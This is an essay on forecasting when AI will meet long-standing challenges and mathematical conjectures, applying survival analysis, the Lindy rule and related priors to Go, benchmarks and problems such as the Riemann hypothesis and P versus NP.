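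The list's entries are debatable. It dates human-level recognition of spontaneous speech to 1994, when programs still got around half the words in phone calls wrong. Deep Blue owed more to its custom chips than to a database of grandmaster games. Wissner-Gross chose which algorithm and dataset to count as the main ones for each advance. Still, the list shows that a writer can make the same advances look slow or fast by choosing the date to measure from.

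The same problem affects ARC-AGI-1 and GPQA. ARC-AGI-1 stood for five years or six months, depending on the start date. Models outscored experts on GPQA ten months after the test's release, but *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) cites a figure of 15 months, measured from when models scored 33%.

Using the date of declaration throughout avoids mixing clocks, but it creates another illusion. Machines met six of the nine older challenges between 2015 and 2019:

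| Challenge | Declared | Standing time |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1985 | 31 years |
| Switchboard | 1992–93 | About 24 years |
| Poker | 1998 | 21 years |
| StarCraft | 2003 | 16 years |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 6 years |
| Winograd | 2011 | 8 years |

The later a challenge was declared, the less time it generally took to meet, because the challenges were met at nearly the same time. Deep neural networks were essential to meeting five of the six, all except poker. Go, declared a challenge in 1985, took five times as long as the challenge declared in 2009 because it was declared much longer before a suitable method existed, not because problems had become easier.

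### What survives the objections

A challenge declared between 2015 and 2021 was much more likely to be met within five years than one declared earlier. That result doesn't depend on truncation bias, and lower standards for human-level performance explain only part of it. The rest is most likely because deep learning, a general method, already existed when the later challenges were declared, and large companies were spending heavily on it. Earlier challenges often went unmet until that method was developed.

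The evidence for a continuing decline since 2015 is much weaker. The language tests of 2016 to 2019 stood for 9 to 28 months, MMLU and MATH for more than three years, and GPQA and the last two ARC-AGI versions for 5 to 14½ months. Truncation bias affects the last group most, and that group has only three members. Robot scores show that progress has sped up in some areas, but the standing times of benchmarks measure this poorly because test-makers keep adjusting the difficulty.

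A fair comparison would use a list of challenges compiled as they were declared, before anyone knew which would last. It would time each challenge from its declaration, follow all of them for the same number of years, and require the same level of human skill, such as that of the median professional. It would also treat challenges that machines met using the same method as related. Survival methods such as the Kaplan–Meier estimator could then account for the challenges that machines have not yet met.

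The hardest part would be measuring how far machines were below human level when each challenge was declared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could help. It rates AI models and benchmarks on one scale by linking tests that share some of the same models, and the scale can be used to detect accelerations. Yang and colleagues checked their similar scale for robots by hiding a program's results on one benchmark and predicting them from the others. The predicted averages were off by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for a guess based on how other programs had done. If researchers also gave these tests to people of different skill levels, they could put human level on the same scale and compare how fast machines approached it in different periods.

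## Survival analysis and the Lindy rule applied to open challenges

To forecast with survival analysis how much longer an open challenge will stand, we have to assume how its chance of being met changes over time. Under the *Lindy rule*, a challenge that has stood for 40 years has an even chance of standing for another 40. The rule did badly on the challenges that were open in 2015, because machines met most of them within five years, whatever their age. It is still a reasonable guess when we know only a challenge's age.

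### Estimating survival with open cases

The *survival function*, S(t), is the share of challenges still open t years after their declaration. The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that machines meet a challenge that is still open. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the relation between them:

S(t) = exp(−H),

where H is the hazard rate added up over the t years. At a constant 10% a year for five years, H is 0.5, which leaves 61% of challenges open.

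The Kaplan–Meier estimator works out the survival function directly from data. Each time machines meet a challenge, it multiplies the share still open by

1 − d/n,

where n is the number of challenges under observation just before that point and d is the number that machines meet then. An open challenge counts in n for as long as anyone has observed it, then drops out without lowering the share. Take six invented challenges. Machines met four of them, after 2, 4, 10 and 15 years, and the other two are still open after 6 and 20 years.

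| Years since declaration | Under observation | What happens | Multiply by | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | Met | 5/6 | 83% |
| 4 | 5 | Met | 4/5 | 67% |
| 6 | 4 | Data end, still open | – | 67% |
| 10 | 3 | Met | 2/3 | 44% |
| 15 | 2 | Met | 1/2 | 22% |
| 20 | 1 | Data end, still open | – | 22% |

The estimated half-life is ten years, the point at which the share of challenges still unmet first drops below half. The median of the four finished cases alone is seven years.

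The estimate stops at 20 years, because no challenge in the data is older than that. Extending it requires a model, and the simplest assumes a constant hazard rate. Dividing the four successes by the 57 years that the six challenges stood in total gives a rate of 7% a year and a half-life of just under ten years. The rate was 7.7% a year in each challenge's first five years and 6.5% afterwards, but with only two successes in each period, this is weak evidence that the rate is constant.

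### Three assumptions about the hazard rate

If the hazard rate is constant, a challenge's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will stand. Radioactive atoms decay this way, and a challenge that needed one lucky idea would behave the same way if the idea were equally likely to come in any year.

Under the Lindy rule, a challenge that has stood for t years has a probability of

t / (t + s)

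of standing for at least another s years. Setting s equal to t gives one half, so the median remaining time equals the present age. The hazard rate is 1/t, which means that a challenge's chance of falling in the coming year is about 10% when it is ten years old and 2% when it is 50. In a blog post, *The Lindy effect* (2012), John D. Cook contrasts this falling rate with the constant rate of atoms and the rising rate of people.

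The hazard rate could also depend on the calendar date. If computers, data and methods improve for everyone at once, every open challenge becomes easier to meet, however long it has stood. Here are the forecasts for two challenges, one 40 years old and the other five:

| Assumption | Met within 5 years, if 40 years old | Met within 5 years, if 5 years old | Met in the 5 years after that, if still open |
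|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, half-life of 10 years | 29% | 29% | 29% for both |
| Lindy rule | 11% | 50% | 10% and 33% |
| Rate of 5% a year now, doubling every 2 years | 49% | 49% | 98% for both |

With enough data, a graph can help distinguish a constant hazard rate from the Lindy rule. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) describes the method for extinct species. If the logarithm of the share surviving falls in a straight line over time, the hazard rate is constant. If the line is straight only when time is also on a logarithmic scale, survival follows a power law, as it does under the Lindy rule. Even-toed hoofed mammals turned out to have a constant extinction rate. Because the graph plots survival against age, it can't show whether the rate depends on the calendar date.

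In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an AI agent working on a long task has a constant chance of failing per minute. If so, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. More data later led him to withdraw the idea, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he concluded that the rate probably falls during a task.

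### From a delicatessen to a power law

The rule is named after Lindy's, a delicatessen near Broadway where people in show business discussed the latest successes and failures. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025) traces it to a 1964 magazine article by the journalist Albert Goldman about how long television comedians last. Goldman thought they lasted by rationing their appearances, which is rather different from the modern rule. In 1982 the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot turned the saying into a formula, in which however much work a person has produced, it will on average continue "for an equal additional amount". Nassim Taleb popularised the rule in 2012 for things that don't wear out, such as books and technologies.

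Mandelbrot's version uses the average remaining time, while the formula above uses the median. Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, points out that the two can't both equal the present age. If the average equals the present age, the probability of standing another s years is the square of t/(t + s), so a 40-year-old challenge has a 25% chance of standing 40 more. If the median does, the average is infinite, because a few cases last extremely long.

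### Why old challenges would last longer

The Lindy rule works if challenges differ in difficulty and nobody knows which are the hard ones, even when no challenge becomes harder with age.

Suppose machines have a 50% chance each year of meeting each of 50 easy challenges, and a 5% chance of meeting each of 50 hard ones. In the first year they meet 27.5 of the 100 on average. After five years about 40 are left, nearly all of them hard, and machines meet under 7% of those in the sixth year. The rate for the group has fallen by three-quarters, although the yearly chance of meeting each remaining challenge has stayed the same.

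With a suitable spread of difficulty, this process produces the Lindy rule. Suppose that each challenge has its own constant hazard rate k, and that these rates follow a *gamma distribution*, a flexible curve for positive numbers whose height is proportional to

k^(a−1) × e^(−bk).

Averaging e^(−kt) over all the rates gives the share still open after t years:

S(t) = (b / (b + t))^a.

This is a power law, and an open challenge that has stood for t years has a hazard rate of a/(b + t), which falls as it ages. With a = 1, the probability that it stands for another s years is (b + t)/(b + t + s), which is almost exactly the Lindy rule once t is much larger than b. If b is five years, for example, the hazard rate is 20% a year for a new challenge and 2.2% a year for one that has stood for 40 years, and the older challenge has a median remaining time of 45 years.

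The result also holds without a gamma distribution. Ord gets the same long-run pattern by assuming that all rates between zero and some maximum are equally likely. The pattern does require that some rates can be extremely close to zero. If every challenge has at least some minimum chance of being met each year, the effect eventually fades.

Ord also shows that the Lindy effect holds even if the individual rates rise as a power of time, such as its square. Older challenges still have longer expected futures, because their survival is evidence that they started out very hard. The effect disappears if the rates rise exponentially, which may be why it doesn't apply to human lifespans. This is a serious problem for applying the Lindy rule to AI challenges, because the computing power available to meet them has grown roughly exponentially.

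### Gott's argument and the six dogs

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same formula without assuming anything about difficulty. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and reasoned that he was seeing it at a random moment in its life. There was a 50% chance that this moment was in the middle half of its life, in which case it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The wall fell 20 years later.

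Gott published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Copernicus had removed the Earth from its special place at the centre of the universe, and Gott argued that we should not expect to be living at a special time either. He usually forecasts, with 95% confidence, that something will last for between 1/39 of its present age and 39 times that age from now. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott reports that this range was right for 295 of the 312 world leaders whose cases he could settle, and for all 40 of the New York shows that had closed by then.

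The physicist Carlton Caves thought these successes proved very little. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the random-moment argument works only if we don't know the age of the thing we are observing. Once we know it, the forecast depends on how long such things usually last. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age. The rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so, and Caves offered two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008.

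Gott replied that the formula applies to a dog chosen at random, or to all 24, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. That is a fair defence of the 95% range as an average over many cases. But it also rules out the most common use people want to make of the rule in AI, which is to pick a famously old challenge and predict that it will last.

The moment of the forecast often isn't random either. Gott would not use his formula at a wedding, because the guests are there to see a marriage begin. People likewise tend to make forecasts about a challenge when someone has just declared it or when machines are getting close. A reader's comment on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* adds that if the number of people interested in a question grows exponentially, half of them will be asking it within one doubling time of the end. Gott's reasoning then gives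 a shorter wait.

Ord explains how the Lindy rule can pass Gott's tests and still forecast badly. If we guess every year that something will last as long again as it already has, half of our guesses will be too low and half too high, whatever its real pattern of survival. For Simon and Newell's chess challenge, the rule would have put the champion's defeat too early from 1957 to 1977 and too late after that. The rule is right about every challenge once, at the halfway point, and it predicts the latest dates just before machines succeed.

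### Go in May 2014

In May 2014, Wired published Rémi Coulom's guess that a machine would beat a top Go player in "maybe ten years". The first Go program had appeared 46 years earlier, so the Lindy rule put the chance of such a win within two years at 2/(46 + 2), or about 4%. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 22 months later.

The forecast depends heavily on where the clock starts:

| Clock starts with | Age in May 2014 | Chance of defeat within 2 years | Median date |
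|---|---|---|---|
| First program, 1968 | 46 years | 4% | 2060 |
| Ing Prize, 1985 | 29 years | 6% | 2043 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, 2006 | 8 years | 20% | 2022 |

The last row gives the best forecast, but choosing 2006 requires knowing that tree search had changed the field. Someone who knew that could have forecast directly from the programs' improving results.

A single miss counts against the Lindy rule but can't refute it, because events with a 4% chance happen about once in 24 times. Coulom's guess, read as a constant hazard rate with a half-life of ten years, gave a 13% chance of defeat within two years, so AlphaGo's win was about three times as likely on his view as on the Lindy rule. Anyone who had thought the two equally plausible should now favour Coulom's by three to one. Even that modest shift is too large if we picked Go because the result surprised people.

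The forecast was correct by Gott's standard, since the actual 22 months fell within his 95% range for Go of 14 months to 1,794 years. But a range that wide would hardly have helped anyone decide whether to work on the problem.

### Seven challenges in January 2015

A better test uses one date for many challenges. Seven of the older ones in this history were open in January 2015. The table gives the Lindy rule's forecast for each, counted from the same declarations as before:

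| Challenge | Age in January 2015 | Lindy chance of success by the end of 2019 | Met by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 30 years | 14% | Yes |
| Diplomacy | 27 years | 16% | No |
| Switchboard | 22 years | 19% | Yes |
| Poker | 17 years | 23% | Yes |
| StarCraft | 11 years | 31% | Yes |
| ImageNet | 6 years | 45% | Yes |
| Winograd | 4 years | 56% | Yes |

The chances add up to about two expected successes, but machines succeeded in six of the seven cases. If the outcomes were independent, a result that extreme would have a probability of about 0.2%.

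The list may be biased by hindsight, because it contains no challenge that was open in 2015 and is still open now. Including such challenges would make the Lindy rule look better. If each was about 20 years old in 2015, about 20 of them would have to be missing for the forecast to have been right on average. Some surely are missing, but probably not 20 with success criteria as clear as those of the listed challenges.

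Assuming a constant hazard rate would have given an even worse forecast. Before 2015, the nine older challenges had stood for a combined total of about 160 years, and machines had met two of them, a rate of just over 1% a year. At that rate, the expected number of successes among the remaining seven over the next five years was less than 0.5. Machines met all seven between 2015 and 2022, over about 26 more years of combined standing time, a rate of about 27% a year.

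This looks like a hazard rate that rises with the calendar date. Part of the rise comes from choosing only challenges that machines eventually met, since all of those successes must come before the present. To allow for that, suppose each challenge was equally likely to be met in any year from its declaration to the end of 2026. About five of the nine should then have been met before 2015, so the actual count of two is still surprisingly low.

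The calendar model therefore fits the record best, but this is much easier to see in hindsight. Nobody could have estimated the coming rise from two successes in 160 years. A forecaster in 2015 would have needed other evidence, such as how quickly neural networks were improving at images and speech.

### Shared causes, neglect and dropped challenges

The Kaplan–Meier estimator and the constant-rate model both normally treat successes as independent. When one advance meets several challenges, as BERT-type networks and o1 did, the usual margins of error are too narrow. A forecast for a group of open challenges should allow for most of them being met together or hardly any being met.

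Age is also a poor measure of a challenge's difficulty, as the long neglect of Diplomacy shows. The unrestricted version of Dota 2 has been open since August 2017, so under the Lindy rule it has an even chance of lasting until 2036. But OpenAI stopped competing in 2019, and most of the years since reflect lost interest rather than difficulty.

The Lean and open-source version of the Olympiad challenge has stood for seven years and three months, so the Lindy rule gives a median end date of early 2034. But several companies already have systems at or near gold level, and the obstacle is that they have mostly not released one before the contest. Whether they do is a business decision, and the challenge's age is little help in predicting it.

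Dropping a challenge from the data when its sponsor abandons it causes a further error. The Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes that cases that leave observation would have lasted about as long as those that stay. But sponsors are more likely to give up on challenges that look hopeless, as the Ing Foundation may have done with Go in 2000. Suppose that, of the six invented cases, the one that left at six years was abandoned by its sponsor and would otherwise have stood for 30. The true share still open at 15 years would then be 33%, not the estimated 22%. Counting abandoned challenges as still open avoids this error.

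### Counting attempts instead of years

The best defence of the Lindy rule is that a challenge's age is still some evidence of how long it will last when we know nothing else. If one challenge has stood for 50 years and another for a month, it is sensible to expect the older one to last longer. Ord thinks the rule may even give the best possible guess when age is the only relevant information. Caves criticises the rule but also accepts it for cases with no identifiable time scale.

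Such cases are rare. Caves uses the example of the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that by 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, the year they did win. Assuming that every team has an equal chance each year, which requires knowing only the number of teams, raises the figure to 26%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps the idea that past failures are evidence but changes what counts as a failure. He wanted to forecast artificial general intelligence, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. His starting point was Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from the early nineteenth century. After n failures in a row, it gives the next attempt a chance of

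1 / (n + 2).

Laplace's rule, with each year since 1956 counted as one failed attempt, gave about a 20% chance of success by 2036. The Lindy rule gives the same answer because it is nearly the same formula, applied to continuous time instead of separate attempts.

Davidson found the 20% too high, because Laplace's rule starts by giving the very first attempt a 50% chance. It would also give any new challenge a 91% chance of success within ten years, which is even more optimistic than Simon and Newell were about chess. He replaced the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, 1/N, based on how long ambitious research projects usually take. In the simplest version, the chance after n failures is

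1 / (N + n).

Davidson's central choice for N was 300. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance of success by 2036 is 4%. In effect, he applies the Lindy rule after adding N − 1 imaginary years to the project's age. When N is large, a few decades of real failure make little difference, so the forecast depends mostly on how hard the project seemed at the start.

He then tried defining attempts by research work and computing power instead of years. One version counts each 1% increase in the total years worked by AI researchers as an attempt. Another counts each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system.

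| What counts as an attempt | Central estimate for general intelligence by 2036, made in 2021 |
|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% |
| 1% more research work | 8% |
| 1% more computing power | 15% |

The estimates rise because Davidson expected work and computing power to grow unusually fast. For example, suppose a challenge has stood for 30 years, during which the available computing power doubled 20 times, and the next five years will bring ten more doublings. Applying the Lindy rule to years gives a 14% chance that the challenge will be met in those five years, while applying it to doublings gives 33%.

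This way of counting also answers part of the objection about exponential growth. If computing power grows by the same percentage each year, every year contains the same number of 1% increases, and a challenge's age in years is a fair measure of the attempts so far. The Lindy rule fails if growth speeds up, or if success depends on the absolute amount of computing power rather than its percentage growth. Davidson assumed that success depends on percentage growth and acknowledged that this was not a trivial claim.

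Davidson's method has its own weaknesses. It needs a forecast of future spending. When he counts computing power from 1956, his central estimate is 7% if the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the work, objected that there is no clear-cut first trial. Davidson partly addressed this by trying different start dates, which made little difference when he counted years but more when he counted work or computing power.

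The simple model also unrealistically gives the first attempt the best chance of success. Beating the best Go players took both tree search and neural networks, so a win in 1968 was far less likely than one in 2016. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps. In these, the chance of success started very low, rose to a peak and then slowly declined. After about 50 years, their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's, because they included no information about how many steps were left.

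Davidson deliberately left out all information about how close machines were to the goal, and acknowledged that some people would consider it the most important evidence. It was the most important evidence for Go in 2014, when the shrinking handicaps pointed to a wait of three and a half to six and a half years, while the age of the challenge pointed to 29 or 46 years.

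## Waiting times of mathematical conjectures, and the proofs of 2026

Mathematics is the only field where researchers published survival statistics on open problems before AI began to solve them, so the statistics could be checked against later events. By those statistics, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, had about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it that November with the company's AI, Claude. Two studies had put the chance of solving the P versus NP problem by 2024 at 41% and 50%, but it is still open.

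A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed and nobody has yet proved or disproved. Few of the people who proposed conjectures had machines in mind, so a conjecture's age isn't comparable with the 39½ years that the chess challenge stood. But most conjectures have a known starting year, and a proof or a counterexample settles them with little room for argument about what counts as success.

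### Three estimates from before AI

In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that P versus NP had roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They based the estimate on how long 18 other mathematical problems, all already solved, had taken. A reader objected that leaving out unsolved problems introduced truncation bias. A reply in the magazine the next February added that the method assumes the chance of success stays constant over centuries, although there are now far more mathematicians, and they have computers.

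Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, estimated waiting times from Wikipedia's list of conjectures. They could date 144 conjectures, 60 solved and 84 open. The number of conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. They simulated lists that grew at this rate and adjusted the waiting times until the results resembled the real list. They ignored waits of under 20 years, because Wikipedia probably misses many conjectures that were solved quickly. The simplest good fit was a constant hazard rate of 0.01 a year, which means that an open conjecture had about a 1% chance of being solved each year.

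That rate means an average wait of 100 years but a half-life of only 69. The share still open after t years is e^(−0.01t), which reaches one half when

t = ln 2 / 0.01 = 69.3.

The average is longer because a few conjectures last for centuries.

The third estimate came from AI Impacts in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator to conjectures that the group had collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely, which implies a hazard rate of 0.6% a year and an average wait of 169 years. Bergal's summary rounds the half-life to "about 100 years", which is easy to confuse with Hisano and Sornette's average of 100 years.

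Arbesman and Courtland's estimate was the shortest because they counted only solved conjectures. The gap between the other two is harder to explain. Part of it may come from the oldest conjectures, since the curve behind the 117-year estimate spans several centuries and has very few cases at the far end. Bergal also lists opposing biases. People may remember an old conjecture because someone solved it, which shortens the estimate, or because it was unusually hard, which lengthens it.

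Hisano and Sornette put little trust in their own figure. Three other distributions fitted the data about as well, and the two researchers concluded that mathematics had changed too much, and the data were too few, for a meaningful answer.

In a later study, *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024), Kang, Fu and colleagues looked at 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long they had taken to prove. But this test could easily miss a change in the hazard rate. If the rate suddenly doubled for every open conjecture, twice as many would be proved each year, but their average age would at first stay the same because they would come from the same pool.

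### What the 41% measured

Hisano and Sornette ended their paper with a forecast of 41% for P versus NP by 2024. They wrote that the calculation also used the growth in the number of mathematicians, but the plain formula gives the same answer:

1 − exp(−0.01 × 53) = 0.41.

The 41% figure is the chance that a problem would be solved in its first 53 years, the time from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated P versus NP precisely, to 2024. By 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, leaving 12. With a constant hazard rate, the years already passed make no difference, so the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 is 1 − exp(−0.12), or 11%.

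| Method | Chance of a solution by 2024 |
|---|---|
| Rate of 1% a year, counted from 1971 | 41% |
| Rate of 1% a year, given that the problem was open in 2012 | 11% |
| Half-life of 117 years, given the same | 7% |
| Lindy rule, given the same | 23% |

Changing the starting year also shows the mistake. The notes *P versus NP problem* trace the question to a letter that Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Counting from that year raises the first figure to 49% but leaves the second at 11%. The second figure should stay the same if a problem's age doesn't help predict when it will be solved. Arbesman and Courtland's 50% probably has the same fault, if they read it off their curve at 53 years.

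The problem was still unsolved at the end of 2024. That outcome was about one and a half times as likely under the corrected forecast, which gave an 11% chance of a solution by then, as under the 41% forecast. It therefore favours the corrected figure only slightly.

### The Erdős problems

AI's first results on open conjectures were mostly on small ones. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, and in 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University asked ChatGPT about one that looked too easy to be open, and ChatGPT found a published solution. By February 2026 AI tools had helped to get about 100 problems marked as solved, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. Most of this work was literature search, though in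 at least two cases a model had found a new proof with little human help.

A problem thought to be open may already have been solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left university, announced on Christmas Day 2025 that a model had solved Erdős problem 333. Within hours, someone else pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. Ten days later the pair solved problem 728 with GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody found an earlier solution.

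Figures reported by companies also need checking. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write that the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved only four of those problems.

In August, Bloom's website listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. He chose the hardest and most interesting open problems for Epoch AI's test of 68 conjectures. The list was fixed in advance, as a fair estimate requires. In the first trial, GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them on a budget of $300 per conjecture, and four other models resolved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and machines had settled 17 of the 68 by 29 October.

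At the old rates, with half-lives of 69 or 117 years, fewer than 0.2 of the 68 conjectures would have been resolved in two to three months. In fact, 17 were resolved, which corresponds to a half-life of five to seven months. Extrapolating from this would be rash, because many of the 17 came from a single OpenAI release on 6 October.

### Four famous problems and the human share

| Problem | Stated | Settled in 2026 | Age | Main human contribution |
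|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 1946 | 20 May | 80 years | Checked and simplified the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | 19 July | 87 years | Chose the problem and ran the model |
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | Prize offered in 2000 | 8 September | 26 years | Earlier research, with credit in dispute |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 20 November | 167 years | Guided the approach |

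The unit distance problem is to determine how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians generally believed Erdős's conjectured answer, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using tools from a distant field, algebraic number theory. Nine mathematicians then explained and simplified the proof in a companion paper, and others improved the result within weeks.

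The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that send each point in space to another by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volume around a point. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if this number is the same everywhere, and not zero, then each output comes from only one input. Alpöge's counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same point. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem to Alpöge. Alpöge credited the discovery to Claude Fable 5. How much he steered the model is unclear, since he didn't publish the prompts with the result.

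The human share is most disputed for Navier–Stokes, the equations of fluid flow. The question is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed. About 10,000 OpenAI agents proved in 88 hours that it can under a smooth outside force. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, points to the human research that preceded those 88 hours. Quanta Magazine reported that in August Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had found a similar singularity in the related Euler equations. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge made heavy use of AI to prove blowup with no outside force.

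### The last three months of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood ones, all the zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that this real part is always exactly ½.

In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but the attempt produced a new result about the percentage of zeros that obey the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work, and the humans involved did little more than encourage it. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that "there is no pathway for any of these approaches" to the hypothesis itself.

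On 6 October an OpenAI model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, the strip also has no zeros with a real part below 1/8, so the proof excluded zeros from a quarter of the strip. Nobody had previously excluded them from a band of any fixed width. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the mathematician Calegari's view that nobody had imagined such a result without a proof of the full hypothesis.

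The full proof came six weeks later. Alpöge announced that he had found it "working with Claude", as quoted in Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026). He says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

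Neither survival formula gave any hint of this. With a half-life of 117 years, the chance for any one year is

1 − 2^(−1/117) = 0.59%.

Under the Lindy rule, a conjecture that is 166 years old at the start of a year has a 1/167 (0.60%) chance of being resolved before the year ends. The agreement between the two rates is a coincidence, because they are equal only at an age of 169 years.

Maynard's remark was about particular approaches, so the November proof doesn't make it wrong. Still, as with Go in 2014, the latest work was much better evidence than the problem's age.

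### Did the hazard rate jump everywhere?

The famous cases alone are weaker evidence of a jump than they look. Hisano and Sornette's list had 84 open conjectures, almost certainly including Riemann's and Keller's. At a rate of 0.6% to 1% a year, an average of 0.5 to 0.8 of them would be settled each year. The chance of two or more in a year is then between 9% and 21%, so it would not be extraordinary. The entries also depend on one another; for example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis also proves the Lindelöf hypothesis.

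Terence Tao described another weakness of success stories in a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the number of attempts, nobody can work out a success rate.

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and in October published results on 372, from most broad areas of mathematics. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions are about 6% of the problems posed, or about 4% counting only results with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14.

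The release also covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI systems. At the old rates, three to five of the 500 would have been solved in a year. Even if many of the 90 were only partly solved, the difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the rate rose sharply for problems well beyond the Erdős ones.

However, attention probably explains much of the progress in the first months of 2026. Erdős problems are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do best, and Bloom had gathered them on one website. He and Adamczewski write that AI's early successes were often on obscure, forgotten problems that needed only small changes to known techniques. The website had sped up the solving of problems before AI did much. From January 2024 to August 2025, its users marked 111 problems as solved, about 7% of the list per year, although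 some of those solutions were old.

Neglect can't explain the later results, because the unit distance problem had been the subject of numerous papers and few questions have had more attention than the Riemann hypothesis. Attempts also now take little computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average October result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, so a forgotten problem can get a serious attempt as easily as a famous one.

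But most of the problems were not completely solved, including about 94% of those OpenAI posed and three-quarters of Bloom's 68. The rate seems to have risen in most fields, but only for a minority of problems in each, and the statistics don't predict which ones. Some of the solved problems shared a method that someone already knew. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems.

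Who chose the target also mattered. Alpöge contributed to the Jacobian, Euler, unforced Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, and he had access to models that outsiders couldn't use. Meanwhile, some people have stopped trying to solve open problems. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he no longer tries, because "there is no point anymore". A hazard rate estimated from human effort will therefore become less relevant even for problems that machines can't yet solve.

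### P versus NP and the mass gap

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to a Quanta Magazine article that month on the related VP versus VNP conjecture. Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post of 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". But Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), sees no good approach and doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

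Half of the Yang–Mills problem is also open. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The other half, the *mass gap*, is to prove that the lightest particle in the theory has mass above zero. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that this was still open in late November.

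If conjectures are solved at a constant rate, P versus NP has a 3% to 5% chance of being solved in the next five years. Under the Lindy rule, the chance is 8%. At the start of 2026, the Riemann hypothesis had about a 3% chance of being solved within five years under both the 117-year half-life and the Lindy rule.

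## Challenges still unmet in December 2026

At least six well-known challenges appear to be unmet in December 2026. The oldest is a football challenge set in 1997, and the newest is a 13-month-old test of paid freelance work. Famous cases like these are a poor guide to how often machines succeed. A fairer sample is a list of 32 tasks for which researchers forecast in 2016 when AI would succeed. AI has met at least 13 of them, including 11 earlier than forecast, and another 11 are overdue or unchecked.

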